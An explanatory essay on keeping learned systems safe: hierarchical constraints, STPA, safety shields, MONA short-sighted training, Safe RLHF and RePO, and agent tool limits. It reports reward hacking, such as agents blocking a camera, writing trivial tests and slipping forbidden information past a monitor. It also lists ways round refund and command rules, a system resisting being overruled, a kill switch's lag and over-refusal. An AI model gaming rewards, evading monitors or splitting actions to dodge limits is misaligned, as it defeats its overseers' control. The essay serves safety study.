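Suppose the van can deliver 60 parcels by cutting through the pedestrian precinct, 59 through the covered arcade beside it, 57 across the station forecourt and 48 by motorway. If the company bans the precinct, the van takes the arcade. If it bans the arcade as well, the van takes the forecourt. Each ban reduces deliveries by one or two parcels and leaves pedestrians about as exposed as before. A single rule forbidding the planner to route the van anywhere pedestrians have priority would block all three routes and send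 the van to the motorway.

According to the article, this problem arises only when the system searches for whatever best meets its objective, the range of options is too large to check, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet these conditions. A programmer who bars a program from the centre square can easily check all the other squares, and none of them has the same strategic role.

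Much of the support for the argument comes from analogies, such as that of companies that respond to a new law by doing something almost identical that the law doesn't cover. A comment on the forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a case from computing. Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, generated strategies for a naval wargame, and when the rules changed, it found a strategy close to the one the new rules had blocked.

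Abstract rules are hard to define, and it is hard for a system to detect when they apply. *Nearest unblocked strategy* acknowledges this with the example of "poisonous", which is one word to a person but covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. A learned detector for such a rule will make mistakes, and an optimiser will tend to find them. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring routes each cross a pedestrian area, and the van's detector misses such an area 2% of the time. If the misses are independent, there is an 87% chance that the detector misses at least one of the 100 areas, and the planner will then choose a route through a missed area.

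The forum post raises the possibility that a system could infer the general rule from a few specific bans, but leaves the question open and warns that the system might learn to manipulate people instead. A commenter on the post thinks the problem is exaggerated, because engineers who patch a system usually know it well enough to write a fairly general patch.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is banned. The company could approve a set of roads and keep the van on them, but the van then couldn't use any good road that nobody has approved.

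I think the argument is about how broad a constraint is, and only indirectly about its layer. A rule for the brakes that keeps the van at least its stopping distance from any person applies in the precinct, the arcade and the forecourt. The rule doesn't keep the van out of those places, but it prevents the collisions that were the main reason for banning the van from them.

### Assigning constraints down the hierarchy

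Leveson's method starts from a harm to the whole system and works downwards. Each level imposes constraints on the level below it and gets reports back. Her example is a chemical reactor that must stay below a certain temperature. The designers decide to cool it with a condenser, so water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If they then put software in charge of the valves, the software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. It can follow this rule without any information about the temperature limit, which is the reason for the rule.

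The system-level rule for the chargers is that the depot draws at most 3 MW. A site controller enforces this by giving each charger a power limit, and the limits must total no more than 3 MW. Each charger must stay within both its own limit and its cable's capacity. If a charger receives no message for five seconds, it drops to 10 kW. Until then, the site controller must treat it as still drawing its last permitted amount.

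Engineers can find the detailed rules using STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists the ways a command can cause a hazard and turns each into a rule for the controller. The table applies this method to the site controller's command "cut power to 10 kW".

| How the command can cause harm | Rule for the site controller |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | Send it whenever the depot draws more than 3 MW |
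| Sending it is itself harmful | Don't send it to a van that is keeping medicines cold |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Send it within one second of an overload |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Keep it in force until the draw has stayed below 2.8 MW for a minute |

Feedback from lower layers matters as much as the commands sent to them. Leveson describes accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to open and their instruments indicated that it had opened when it hadn't. The instruments showed only that the valve had power. A site controller would have the same problem if its chargers reported the limit they had received instead of the power they were drawing.

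Leveson supports her account with detailed studies of how missing constraints and bad feedback contributed to accidents. These studies can't show how many accidents the method would prevent. The method also depends on people thinking of the hazard.

### When a proof on a simpler model carries down

A planner usually works with a simplified model of the layers below it. A safety proof on that model applies to the real system only if the model includes every behaviour the real system can show.

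Let α(s) be the model's version of a real state s. The proof carries down under these conditions:

- If the real system can start in s, the model can start in α(s).
- If the real system can move from s to s′, the model can move from α(s) to α(s′).
- If s is unsafe, the model counts α(s) as unsafe.

Every sequence of real states then has a matching sequence in the model. The proof shows that the model cannot reach an unsafe state, so the real system cannot either. Computer scientists call such a model a sound abstraction. The model may also include events that never happen in reality, but these only make the planner more cautious than necessary.

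Suppose half of the 100 chargers have a limit of 50 kW and the other half have a limit of 10 kW, for a total of 3 MW. The site controller then swaps the limits of the two halves. In its model the swap is instantaneous, so the total stays at 3 MW and the proof holds in the model. But the real chargers raise their power at once and take five seconds to start lowering it, so for those five seconds all 100 chargers draw 50 kW and the depot draws 5 MW.

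A sound model would include states in which a charger is still drawing its old amount. The swap would then fail the safety check, and the site controller would have to lower the first half and wait for confirmation before raising the others. The depot would draw only 1 MW while the controller waited.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to keep its engines on until it reached the ground. According to Leveson, the software mistook sensor noise for a sign of landing and shut the engines down during the descent, and the lander was lost. Checking the software against this rule in a model where the signal appears only on the ground would have missed the fault, because such a model leaves out the noise.

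If the limit is on the probability of harm, the model must include every possible event and must not underestimate how likely the harmful ones are.

### A safety layer that optimises nothing

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a controller whose lower layer only enforces safety. A learned planner proposes a change to a simulated power grid, such as disconnecting a line. The lower layer simulates the next step and blocks the change if it would push any line above its thermal limit.

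In the hardest test, a small grid lost a line at the start of each episode. The table shows averages over 20 episodes of at most 200 steps. A peak load of 1 corresponds to the thermal limit.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak load | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single learned policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single policy with safety layer | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Planner with safety layer | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

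The safety layer tripled the single policy's survival time, but the average peak load was still 14% over the limit the layer was supposed to enforce. One likely reason is that the layer looks only one step ahead. Another is its fallback after blocking an action, which Malik describes in one place as choosing the closest safe action and in another as leaving the grid unchanged. Leaving the grid unchanged doesn't help if a line is already overloaded.

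With the planner, the safety layer blocked only one action in every four episodes, so the planner was probably responsible for most of the result. Malik doesn't report how the planner performed without the safety layer in this test. The planner's reward also penalised overloads, so both layers had some information about safety, although the safety constraint governs only the lower one.

On a larger grid that the policies had not trained on, all the controllers survived for 200 steps. Peak load was 0.88 for the single policy, 0.91 for the safety layer without the planner, 0.98 for the planner alone and 0.87 for the full system, which combines the two. The full system was barely better than the single policy there, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the small grid. All the results are from simulation, and the paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, so they need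 an independent check.

### Barrier functions inside skills

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) puts the hard constraints one layer higher, inside the skills. In the paper's traffic simulations, each car has an upper policy that chooses a skill and a lower policy that carries it out. At every step, the lower policy chooses its controls by solving a small optimisation problem, in which barrier functions keep the car away from other cars and the edge of the road. The upper policies learn together from a shared reward, so that the cars cooperate.

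The table shows the share of cars that reached their destination. The last two columns are for versions in which the upper policy chose skills at random or a standard controller without barrier functions replaced the skills.

| Setting | Full system | Best rival | Random skills | No barrier functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, 15 cars | 99% | 48% | 94% | 0% |
| Intersection, 30 cars | 97% | 73% | 86% | 14% |
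| Roundabout, 30 cars | 99% | 85% | 68% | 0% |
| Bottleneck, 25 cars | 99% | 75% | 65% | 0% |
| Tollgate, 40 cars | 99% | 11% | 91% | 0% |

The comparison methods were single-layer and relied on penalties for crashes. Making those penalties five or ten times larger at the bottleneck didn't reliably help. The best comparison method's success rate fell from 75% to 72% with the fivefold increase and to 66% with the tenfold increase.

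Removing the barrier functions hurt performance far more than choosing skills at random. But the replacement controller may have been poor, which would exaggerate the difference. In a fairer test, Ahmad and colleagues kept the skills and switched off the road-edge constraints at random, half of the time. Success fell to between 55% and 92%, similar to the range with random skills. So both layers matter, at least for getting cars to their destinations.

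Ahmad and colleagues prove that if the cars start in a safe state and satisfy the barrier constraints at every step, they stay safe. This proof doesn't depend on which skills the upper policy chooses, so random choices shouldn't cause any crashes. About a third of the cars at the bottleneck failed when skills were chosen at random, but the results don't separate crashes from cars that got stuck and ran out of time, so they can't show whether the guarantee held.

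There is some evidence that the barrier functions didn't always keep cars away from the edge of the road. When the lanes at the intersection were 3.25 m wide instead of 3.5 m, the success rate fell from 97% to 90%, and in some of the failures the car hit the road edge. The barrier functions use an approximate model of the vehicle, and the theorem doesn't show that there is always an action that satisfies every constraint at once.

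### One cost model at both layers

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, apply safety at two layers with a system called ITES. Its upper policy sets a subgoal about ten steps ahead, and its lower policy moves the robot towards it. A network called the cost model estimates the probability that a state is safe. Training pushes the upper policy towards subgoals that the cost model rates as safe.

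The lower policy needs its own safety training because a robot can do damage on the way to a safe place, for example by going too fast. A second network, the world model, predicts where the robot's next few actions will take it. The cost model then rates one predicted state, picked at random, because rating all of them made training less stable.

At first the upper policy learned to choose subgoals that were safe but that the lower policy couldn't reach, such as a point just behind an obstacle. The cost model rates only the subgoal, not the path to it. This is another gap in a planner's model, which includes the two safe places but not the obstacle between them.

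Gorbov and colleagues solved this with a third network, which estimates the total cost up to the end of the episode if the upper policy picks a given subgoal. It learns from the costs the robot incurs, so its estimate includes those incurred on the way to the subgoal. Suppose the point behind the wall is 99% likely to be safe but leads to an average cost of 40. A point beside the wall is 95% likely to be safe and leads to an average cost of 10. The cost model rates the first point as safer. With a budget of 25, a Lagrange multiplier raises the penalty on expected cost until the upper policy chooses the second.

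ITES was tested on a four-legged robot in two simulated mazes, where each step near a wall incurred a cost of 1, and on a robot arm pushing an object past a hazardous area.

| Task | Budget | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 |

Most single-layer methods almost never succeeded. Several stayed within the cost budget, but according to Gorbov and colleagues this was mainly because the robot stood still. The best single-layer method succeeded 38% of the time in the C-shaped maze, with an average cost of 83.6.

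According to the abstract, ITES consistently meets its budget across training runs, but the paper's result for the C-shaped maze, a cost of 15.2 ± 17.3, casts doubt on this. If 17.3 is the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the budget of 25, because five values between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 can't have a standard deviation that large.

In the same maze, Gorbov and colleagues also tried safety training at only one layer. Adding it to the upper layer substantially reduced the cost. Costs varied more when the lower layer had no safety training, because the robot could break the limit on its way to a safe subgoal.

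When both layers use the same cost model, they miss the same hazards. After its initial training on 30,000 random steps, the cost model detected only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze, and it took about 500,000 steps to become reasonably accurate. Until then, the upper policy could choose a subgoal in an undetected hazard, and the cost model would not steer the lower policy away from it. A hard limit on the actuators that used its own sensor would be less likely to miss the same hazards.

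## How far ahead should a system be trained to optimise?

A system that trains only on immediate rewards has no incentive to do harm now for a later reward, but it also has no incentive to plan. To keep some of the useful planning, a person or a trusted model can judge how useful each action is likely to be, and the system can train on that judgement instead of on what happens later.

### Discounting and credit assignment

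With a discount factor of γ, a reward k steps away has a weight of γ^k. The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), which engineers often use as a rough measure of the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, or 50 seconds for a van that makes a decision every half second.

Suppose the van parks on a blind bend and another driver hits it ten minutes later. The crash is 1,200 steps away, so it counts only 0.0006% as much as an immediate one with γ = 0.99, and 30% as much with γ = 0.999. A short horizon therefore makes training ignore delayed harm as well as delayed gains.

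Training also requires credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a reward. Engineers can restrict this so that only the last few actions before a reward receive credit for it. Discounting is a softer limit, because a large enough reward still matters even when it is far in the future.

Suppose the van loses points when its own camera records it speeding, and it makes two decisions each morning. The table shows the most it can earn after each first action.

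| First action | Points now | Points at the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the nearest parcel | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Drive down a muddy lane | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The muddy lane earns so much because mud covers the camera, so the van can speed past the school without losing points. With discounting, the totals are 1 + 2γ for delivering the nearest parcel first, 5γ for charging first and 8γ for taking the muddy lane. The muddy lane has the highest total when γ is above 1/6, and the nearest parcel does when γ is below 1/6. The company wants the van to charge first, but no discount factor produces that choice.

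If training counts only the reward from the first step, the van delivers the nearest parcel. Training gives it no incentive to cover the camera or charge. It would still speed if the camera got muddy by accident, because speeding would then increase its reward immediately.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that can make the van charge first. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". An overseer, either a person or a model standing in for one, rates how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task. Training adds this rating to the immediate reward and ignores all later rewards.

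Suppose a dispatcher gives the nearest parcel a rating of 2, charging a 4 and the muddy lane a 1. Adding the immediate points gives totals of 3, 4 and 1, so the van learns to charge. The dispatcher can rate the muddy lane low without knowing about the camera trick, because a detour through mud doesn't look useful.

The method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two of its four stages.

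| Stage | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Run the policy and record each state, action and reward | The same |
| Rate the actions | Not needed | The overseer gives action aᵢ an approval Aᵢ, without using the later outcome |
| Calculate the credit for aᵢ | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … | rᵢ + Aᵢ |
| Update the policy | Make actions with more credit more likely | The same |

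This takes only a small change to the code. The program splits each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs the usual learning algorithm. The follow-up post *MONA Three Month Later* points out that chatbot developers already do something similar, because RLHF usually trains on people's ratings of single replies and so also optimises approval short-sightedly.

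Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence only the current state, reward and approval. Ordinary training also gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward.

### Experiments with two-step tasks

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but wasn't told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The tests' rating counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

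A made-up example shows why ordinary training rewards bad tests. Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 1 and the program passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get a rating of 0.9 and the program passes them all. If ratings are weighted by 0.1, ordinary training gives the thorough tests credit of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial ones 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. MONA compares only the weighted ratings, 0.1 and 0.09, so it favours the thorough tests.

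After about 500 training steps, the model trained normally was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but higher on separate tests not used in training. Both methods used the same feedback, and both models tried the trick during training.

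The setting was somewhat artificial. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

In an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Filan (2025) asked why MONA avoided trivial tests. Trivial tests are correct, so an overseer who checks only correctness should give them full marks. Lindner thought the rating model probably rated thorough tests higher even though its instructions covered only correctness. The researchers hadn't tried ratings based on correctness alone. If both kinds of test received a rating of 1, MONA training would favour neither, and the result would depend on which kind the model tended to write at the start. MONA therefore works even if the overseer can't detect the trick, as long as the overseer rates the good first step at least slightly higher than the bad one.

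In a second experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training taught the model to pass forbidden information to its later step without triggering a monitor, but MONA didn't.

### Longer horizons and imperfect approval

The third experiment used a small grid so that the researchers could vary the horizon. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in.

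With a neural network policy and ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and took the extra reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, those figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also removed this behaviour from a policy that initially used it every time.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons between one step and the whole episode. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to learn the trick. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without the trick. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, longer horizons were safe. A designer can't use the number of steps a trick takes to choose a horizon without knowing what tricks are possible.

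The simulated overseer's ratings in this experiment came from a policy that already solved the intended task perfectly. This is a large advantage that real overseers don't have.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples. One predicted the chance that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other the chance that it was part of the trick. The approval was the first minus the second. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

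That is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have brought back either the intended behaviour or the trick. Heath also reproduced the original result for a simpler learning algorithm, but the 91.5% and 0.0% figures come from the original team's released data and still need to be independently replicated.

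### Rewarding steps or final results

An outcome reward scores only the final result, such as whether a program works, while a process reward scores each step along the way. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that rewarding only the final state of a long task leaves the steps in between unconstrained, so agents can find shortcuts. It recommends more detailed process rewards, along with methods such as MONA.

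Process rewards alone don't remove the problem. In the programming experiment, the model under ordinary training also received a rating for its first step but still learned to write trivial tests. Ordinary training added the later reward to the first step's credit, so the model learned a process that looked acceptable and also led to a high final score. *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025) therefore separates the choice of what to reward from the choice of how far back to pass the credit.

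The source of the step scores matters too. Some developers calculate them automatically from final results, for example by finishing a task many times from a given step and counting the successes. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task, letting a frozen model complete each episode and using the resulting reward as the approval for the first step. The reward hacking came back, even though training was still short-sighted.

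In the van example, suppose an analyst correctly forecasts that the muddy lane will lead to 8 points. If the company uses that forecast as the approval, the van takes the lane. The approval therefore has to reflect how useful the action is for the real task, not how many points it will lead to. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues warn against using a prediction market to set the approval. Traders could notice the trick and correctly predict a high score without telling anyone how the system would get it.

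There is also a case for showing overseers more of what happens. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to show raters the simulated consequences of a chatbot's answer before they judge it. This is meant to reduce flattery, where an answer pleases the rater but doesn't help. Flattery needs only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. Showing raters the consequences can correct their misjudgement of a single answer, but it also gives the system a reason to influence those consequences.

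If the final check is accurate, outcome rewards let a system find good methods that nobody would have approved in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer rating each move would probably have given it a low rating. Go has an exact rule for who wins, so the unusual move did no harm. But when the score is flawed, people often can't tell whether a strange plan is good or exploits the flaw.

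### Judging actions or outcomes

An objective can score the action itself or the resulting state of the world. The collision budget in constrained training applies to outcomes, because it limits the expected number of collisions. Suppose the van's brakes are wearing out, and hitting a bollard now would get them repaired and prevent two collisions later. A policy that minimises total collisions would hit the bollard, but a rule against hitting anything forbids it, even though following the rule leads to more collisions.

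Training on one step at a time makes the first objective behave like the second, because the first then counts only immediate collisions. MONA falls between the two, since its overseer rates actions, but largely by their expected results. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about catastrophe also doesn't apply to a system judged on its actions.

Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an advanced system that follows standard versions of these theories need not be especially safe. The versions he considers include some in which causing harm counts for more than providing an equal benefit, and others that require people's consent. Deontological theories look promising for AI because they are popular, comparatively easy to turn into technical rules and committed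 to avoiding harm, but a system can be moral without being safe, and vice versa.

A rule of the first kind could become dangerous if the system also has a duty to stop others from causing harm. Suppose a system counts harm ten times as heavily as benefit. A delivery with an expected benefit of 5 and an expected harm of 1 then scores −5, so the system refuses to make it. Refusing such deliveries would make the system useless but would do no harm. With the added duty, however, it might try to take every van off the road and prevent people from overruling it.

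One possible reply is to use rules about respecting people's boundaries instead. Such a rule could stop the system from seizing the vans, as long as the rule made no exception for protecting someone else. D'Alessandro noted that a suggestion of this kind resembled libertarian versions of deontology, which philosophers have debated since the 1970s, and advised its supporters to read that literature before starting from scratch. He also agreed with another commenter that powerful AI may exploit the literal wording of its rules, and added that a rule's wording alone doesn't determine how a system will act.

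Engineers could also write safety rules, such as "do not resist being switched off", without trying to capture morality. D'Alessandro's argument is compatible with such rules, and his companion post *Safe AI and moral AI* argues that avoiding large-scale harm should come first when safety and morality conflict. His argument is therefore mainly a reason not to rely on moral rules for safety, and much less a reason to go back to judging outcomes.

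### What short-sighted training costs

MONA's performance depends on what the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn afterwards, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the experts are couriers, the van would choose whichever next action would be best if a courier drove the rest of the shift. This can outperform the couriers, but a route that is better only if the van makes several unusual choices in a row would still get a low rating.

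The MONA paper also proves that if the approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. But "best" here means best by the measured reward, so in the van example such approval would favour the muddy lane.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because better monitoring could still catch most reward hacking. They intended MONA for systems whose reward hacking might go undetected.

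Designers must also decide what counts as one step. If a step is a whole shift, the muddy lane and the speeding fall within the same step, and MONA doesn't separate them. If a step is half a second of steering, the dispatcher has thousands of actions to rate and can't tell what most of them are for. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, provided that no single step could do unacceptable damage.

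The system still has an incentive to make each action look good. A commenter on the post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah worried that training would produce actions that please the judges but achieve nothing. A reply argued that a fairly weak agent would be inefficient rather than useless, because the overseer sees what has happened so far and can approve a correction at the next step. For example, if the agent clicks the wrong link on a restaurant's website, the overseer can approve going back.

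That reply is less convincing for a system that is better at persuasion than its overseer is at judging. Filan raised with Lindner an objection from Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines how the book will continue and approves. If the overseer misjudges where the book is heading, the approval rewards the start of a harmful long-term plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision in general to get harder as a system's abilities move further beyond the overseer's.

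A system may also plan further ahead than its training horizon. Language models learn to predict one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because they learned from text by people who planned. A capable model might work out that an action now would commit its later decisions to some goal, even though training never rewarded it for this. MONA removes a reason to learn such behaviour, but it doesn't remove the ability to plan further ahead or any goal the model already has.

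A harmful plan can also arise by chance, if each of its steps happens to look best to the overseer. Shortening the horizon doesn't always lower the score, either. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, the highest possible total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it chooses a path that looks better over two steps but ends badly at the third. So a designer can't assume that a slightly longer horizon will improve performance, or that a slightly shorter one will rule out a particular trick.

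## Do these limits work on language models?

Constrained training has made small chatbots much less harmful on average, but it can't guarantee that any particular answer is safe. Shields work less well for language models than for driving, because nobody has a model of everything a language model's words and commands might cause. For its most capable models, OpenAI also relies on sealed test environments and monitoring, and stops training when something goes wrong.

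### The same terms for text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send an email or run a program.

| Term | Van | Chatbot | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed, camera view, parcels left | The prompt and the answer so far | The text so far, plus every file, account and website within reach |
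| Action | Steer, accelerate, brake | Write the next token | Write a token or call a tool |
| Episode | One shift | One answer | One task, perhaps with hundreds of tool calls |
| Reward | Parcels delivered | A reward model's score | A score for the finished task |
| Cost | Collisions | A cost model's score for harm | Harm done at any point in the task |

A chatbot usually receives its reward and its cost only at the last token, since both models score the answer as a whole.

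### Safe RLHF

Ordinary RLHF uses a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the two can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

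The helpfulness judgements train the reward model. The cost model learns from the harm judgements, which include both a ranking of the answers and a label of safe or harmful for each. If an answer has cost C, the model's estimate of the probability that it is harmful is

1/(1 + e^(−C))

A cost of 0 means 50%, a cost of 2 means 88% and a cost of −2 means 12%.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the safety limit as C ≤ 0 for every answer. They considered this too hard to train for, so they limited the average instead:

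E[C] + d ≤ 0

where d is a margin that the designer chooses. With d = 3, the average cost has to be −3 or less. Training then adjusts a Lagrange multiplier in the usual way.

Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the model with new prompts and added the successful ones to its training. The share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. Its Elo score for helpfulness was 364 points higher, which on the usual scale corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

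Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one goal but worsened the other, and moderate ones did worse than the adjusted multiplier.

These results cover single answers, not conversations. Some of the test prompts came from the same rounds of attacks as the training prompts, so the 2.45% may not hold against a new kind of attack. The cost model also misclassified about one in seven test answers in the second and third rounds.

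### How a safe answer pays for a harmful one

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a model can meet a limit on average cost while giving an answer that is probably harmful. The model answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the cost model estimates that the second answer is 99% likely to be harmful.

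This problem is worse for a chatbot than for the van. The van's costs are never negative, so limiting their average also limits how many shifts can be very bad. A chatbot's costs can be far below zero, so one extremely safe answer at −10 can offset two harmful ones at 5 each, even though the person who receives a harmful answer gains nothing from someone else's safe one.

Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and found it in a version of Alpaca-7B trained with Safe RLHF. The model's answers had an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit of zero, but the same cost model rated 9.4% of them as unsafe.

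Their method, RePO, replaces C with max(0, C), so a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5 and the average becomes 2.5, which breaks the limit. The average can reach zero only if every answer is safe. Each round of training then works as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model sorts the answers into safe and unsafe.
2. Training pushes the safe answers towards helpfulness alone.
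3. For the unsafe answers, it also penalises cost, with a weight of λ.
4. λ rises in proportion to the average of max(0, C).

With a step size of 0.1, RePO's λ would rise by 0.25 after the two-prompt batch, while an ordinary multiplier would fall by 0.25. RePO's λ can never fall, because the average of max(0, C) is never negative, so Peng and colleagues cap it to keep it from growing too large. They don't treat λ as an ordinary multiplier, because ordinary constrained training has a zero duality gap, which probably no longer holds when the limit leaves no slack.

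The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which learns directly from preference pairs and also limits average harm. The change in helpfulness is in the reward model's units.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
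| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was the safest method on both models, whichever judge was used. It still didn't meet its own limit, since 4% to 9% of its answers had a cost above zero.

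GPT-4's ratings are more informative than those of the cost model in the table, because RePO and Safe RLHF were trained against that same cost model. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated Safe RLHF well above SACPO, but GPT-4 rated SACPO higher. Safe RLHF may have learned to score well on the cost model in ways that didn't make its answers safer. The disagreement could also arise because GPT-4 mostly rated answers to a different set of questions, which would also help explain why its safety rates are lower throughout.

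### Refusing too much

The easiest way for a model to keep every answer safe is to refuse many questions, including harmless ones such as how to kill a frozen program. RePO partly protects against this because it trains the model to make its safe answers helpful, so a needless refusal should earn less reward.

The rise in average helpfulness doesn't prove that this worked. Suppose a chatbot improves by 2 points on 90 harmless prompts and refuses another 10, losing 8 points on each. Its average still rises by 1 point, about as much as RePO's did on Alpaca-7B. Because an average can hide refusals as well as harm, developers need to measure the refusal rate separately, on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

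*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but raises a different objection, that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. A developer who wants high confidence has to allow for chance in the test results. Suppose the limit is zero, and 1,000 new answers have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is then about 0.02, so the model fails even though its measured average is below zero. With 4,000 answers and the same average, the upper end is −0.24 and the model passes. This test accounts for sampling error, but it doesn't correct the cost model's errors or stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones in the average.

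### Tokens, tool calls and whole tasks

Suppose the delivery company gives an agent access to its email, customer records and refund system. The company can limit the agent at three levels, but each leaves some risks uncovered.

| Level | Example of a rule | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Never write the command that deletes a folder | Write a script that assembles the command from pieces |
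| Tool call | Never refund more than £50 at once | Make forty refunds of £50 |
| Whole task | Never refund more than £500 in total | Issue discount codes with another tool |

Rules about tokens work well for enforcing format. Software can mask tokens so that every refund request contains a valid order number, just as a shield masks a van's actions. These rules are poor at preventing harm, because a model can express the same harmful content in many ways.

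Rules about tool calls are stronger. A call has a name and a few definite values, such as an amount and an account, and ordinary software can check these before the call runs. But the software often can't tell from a single call whether it is harmful. For example, emailing a spreadsheet is fine unless it contains customers' addresses.

A rule for the whole task can take this into account. For example, the company could forbid any email to an outsider once the agent has read a customer's record. To enforce this, software only needs to store whether the agent has read a record, like the automaton that stores whether a fragile parcel is on board. But the rule also stops the agent from replying to a customer after looking up her order. Enforcing a more precise rule would require tracking which information ends up in which email, and that is hard when the agent can paraphrase.

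The company could instead train the agent with a cost for the whole task. The training algorithm would then have to determine which of several hundred calls caused the harm. A reward for the finished task can also teach the agent to prepare a trick many calls in advance, which MONA's short-sighted training is meant to prevent.

### A switch for research agents

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a run-time control for its research agents. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that each research job gets an ID. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. A monitoring system can tell Control Room to end the job, and all its later requests then fail. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails until it works again.

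OpenAI says up to 35 seconds can pass between the order to stop and the end of the model's output. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more calls in that time. A program that the agent has started could also keep running after the model has stopped.

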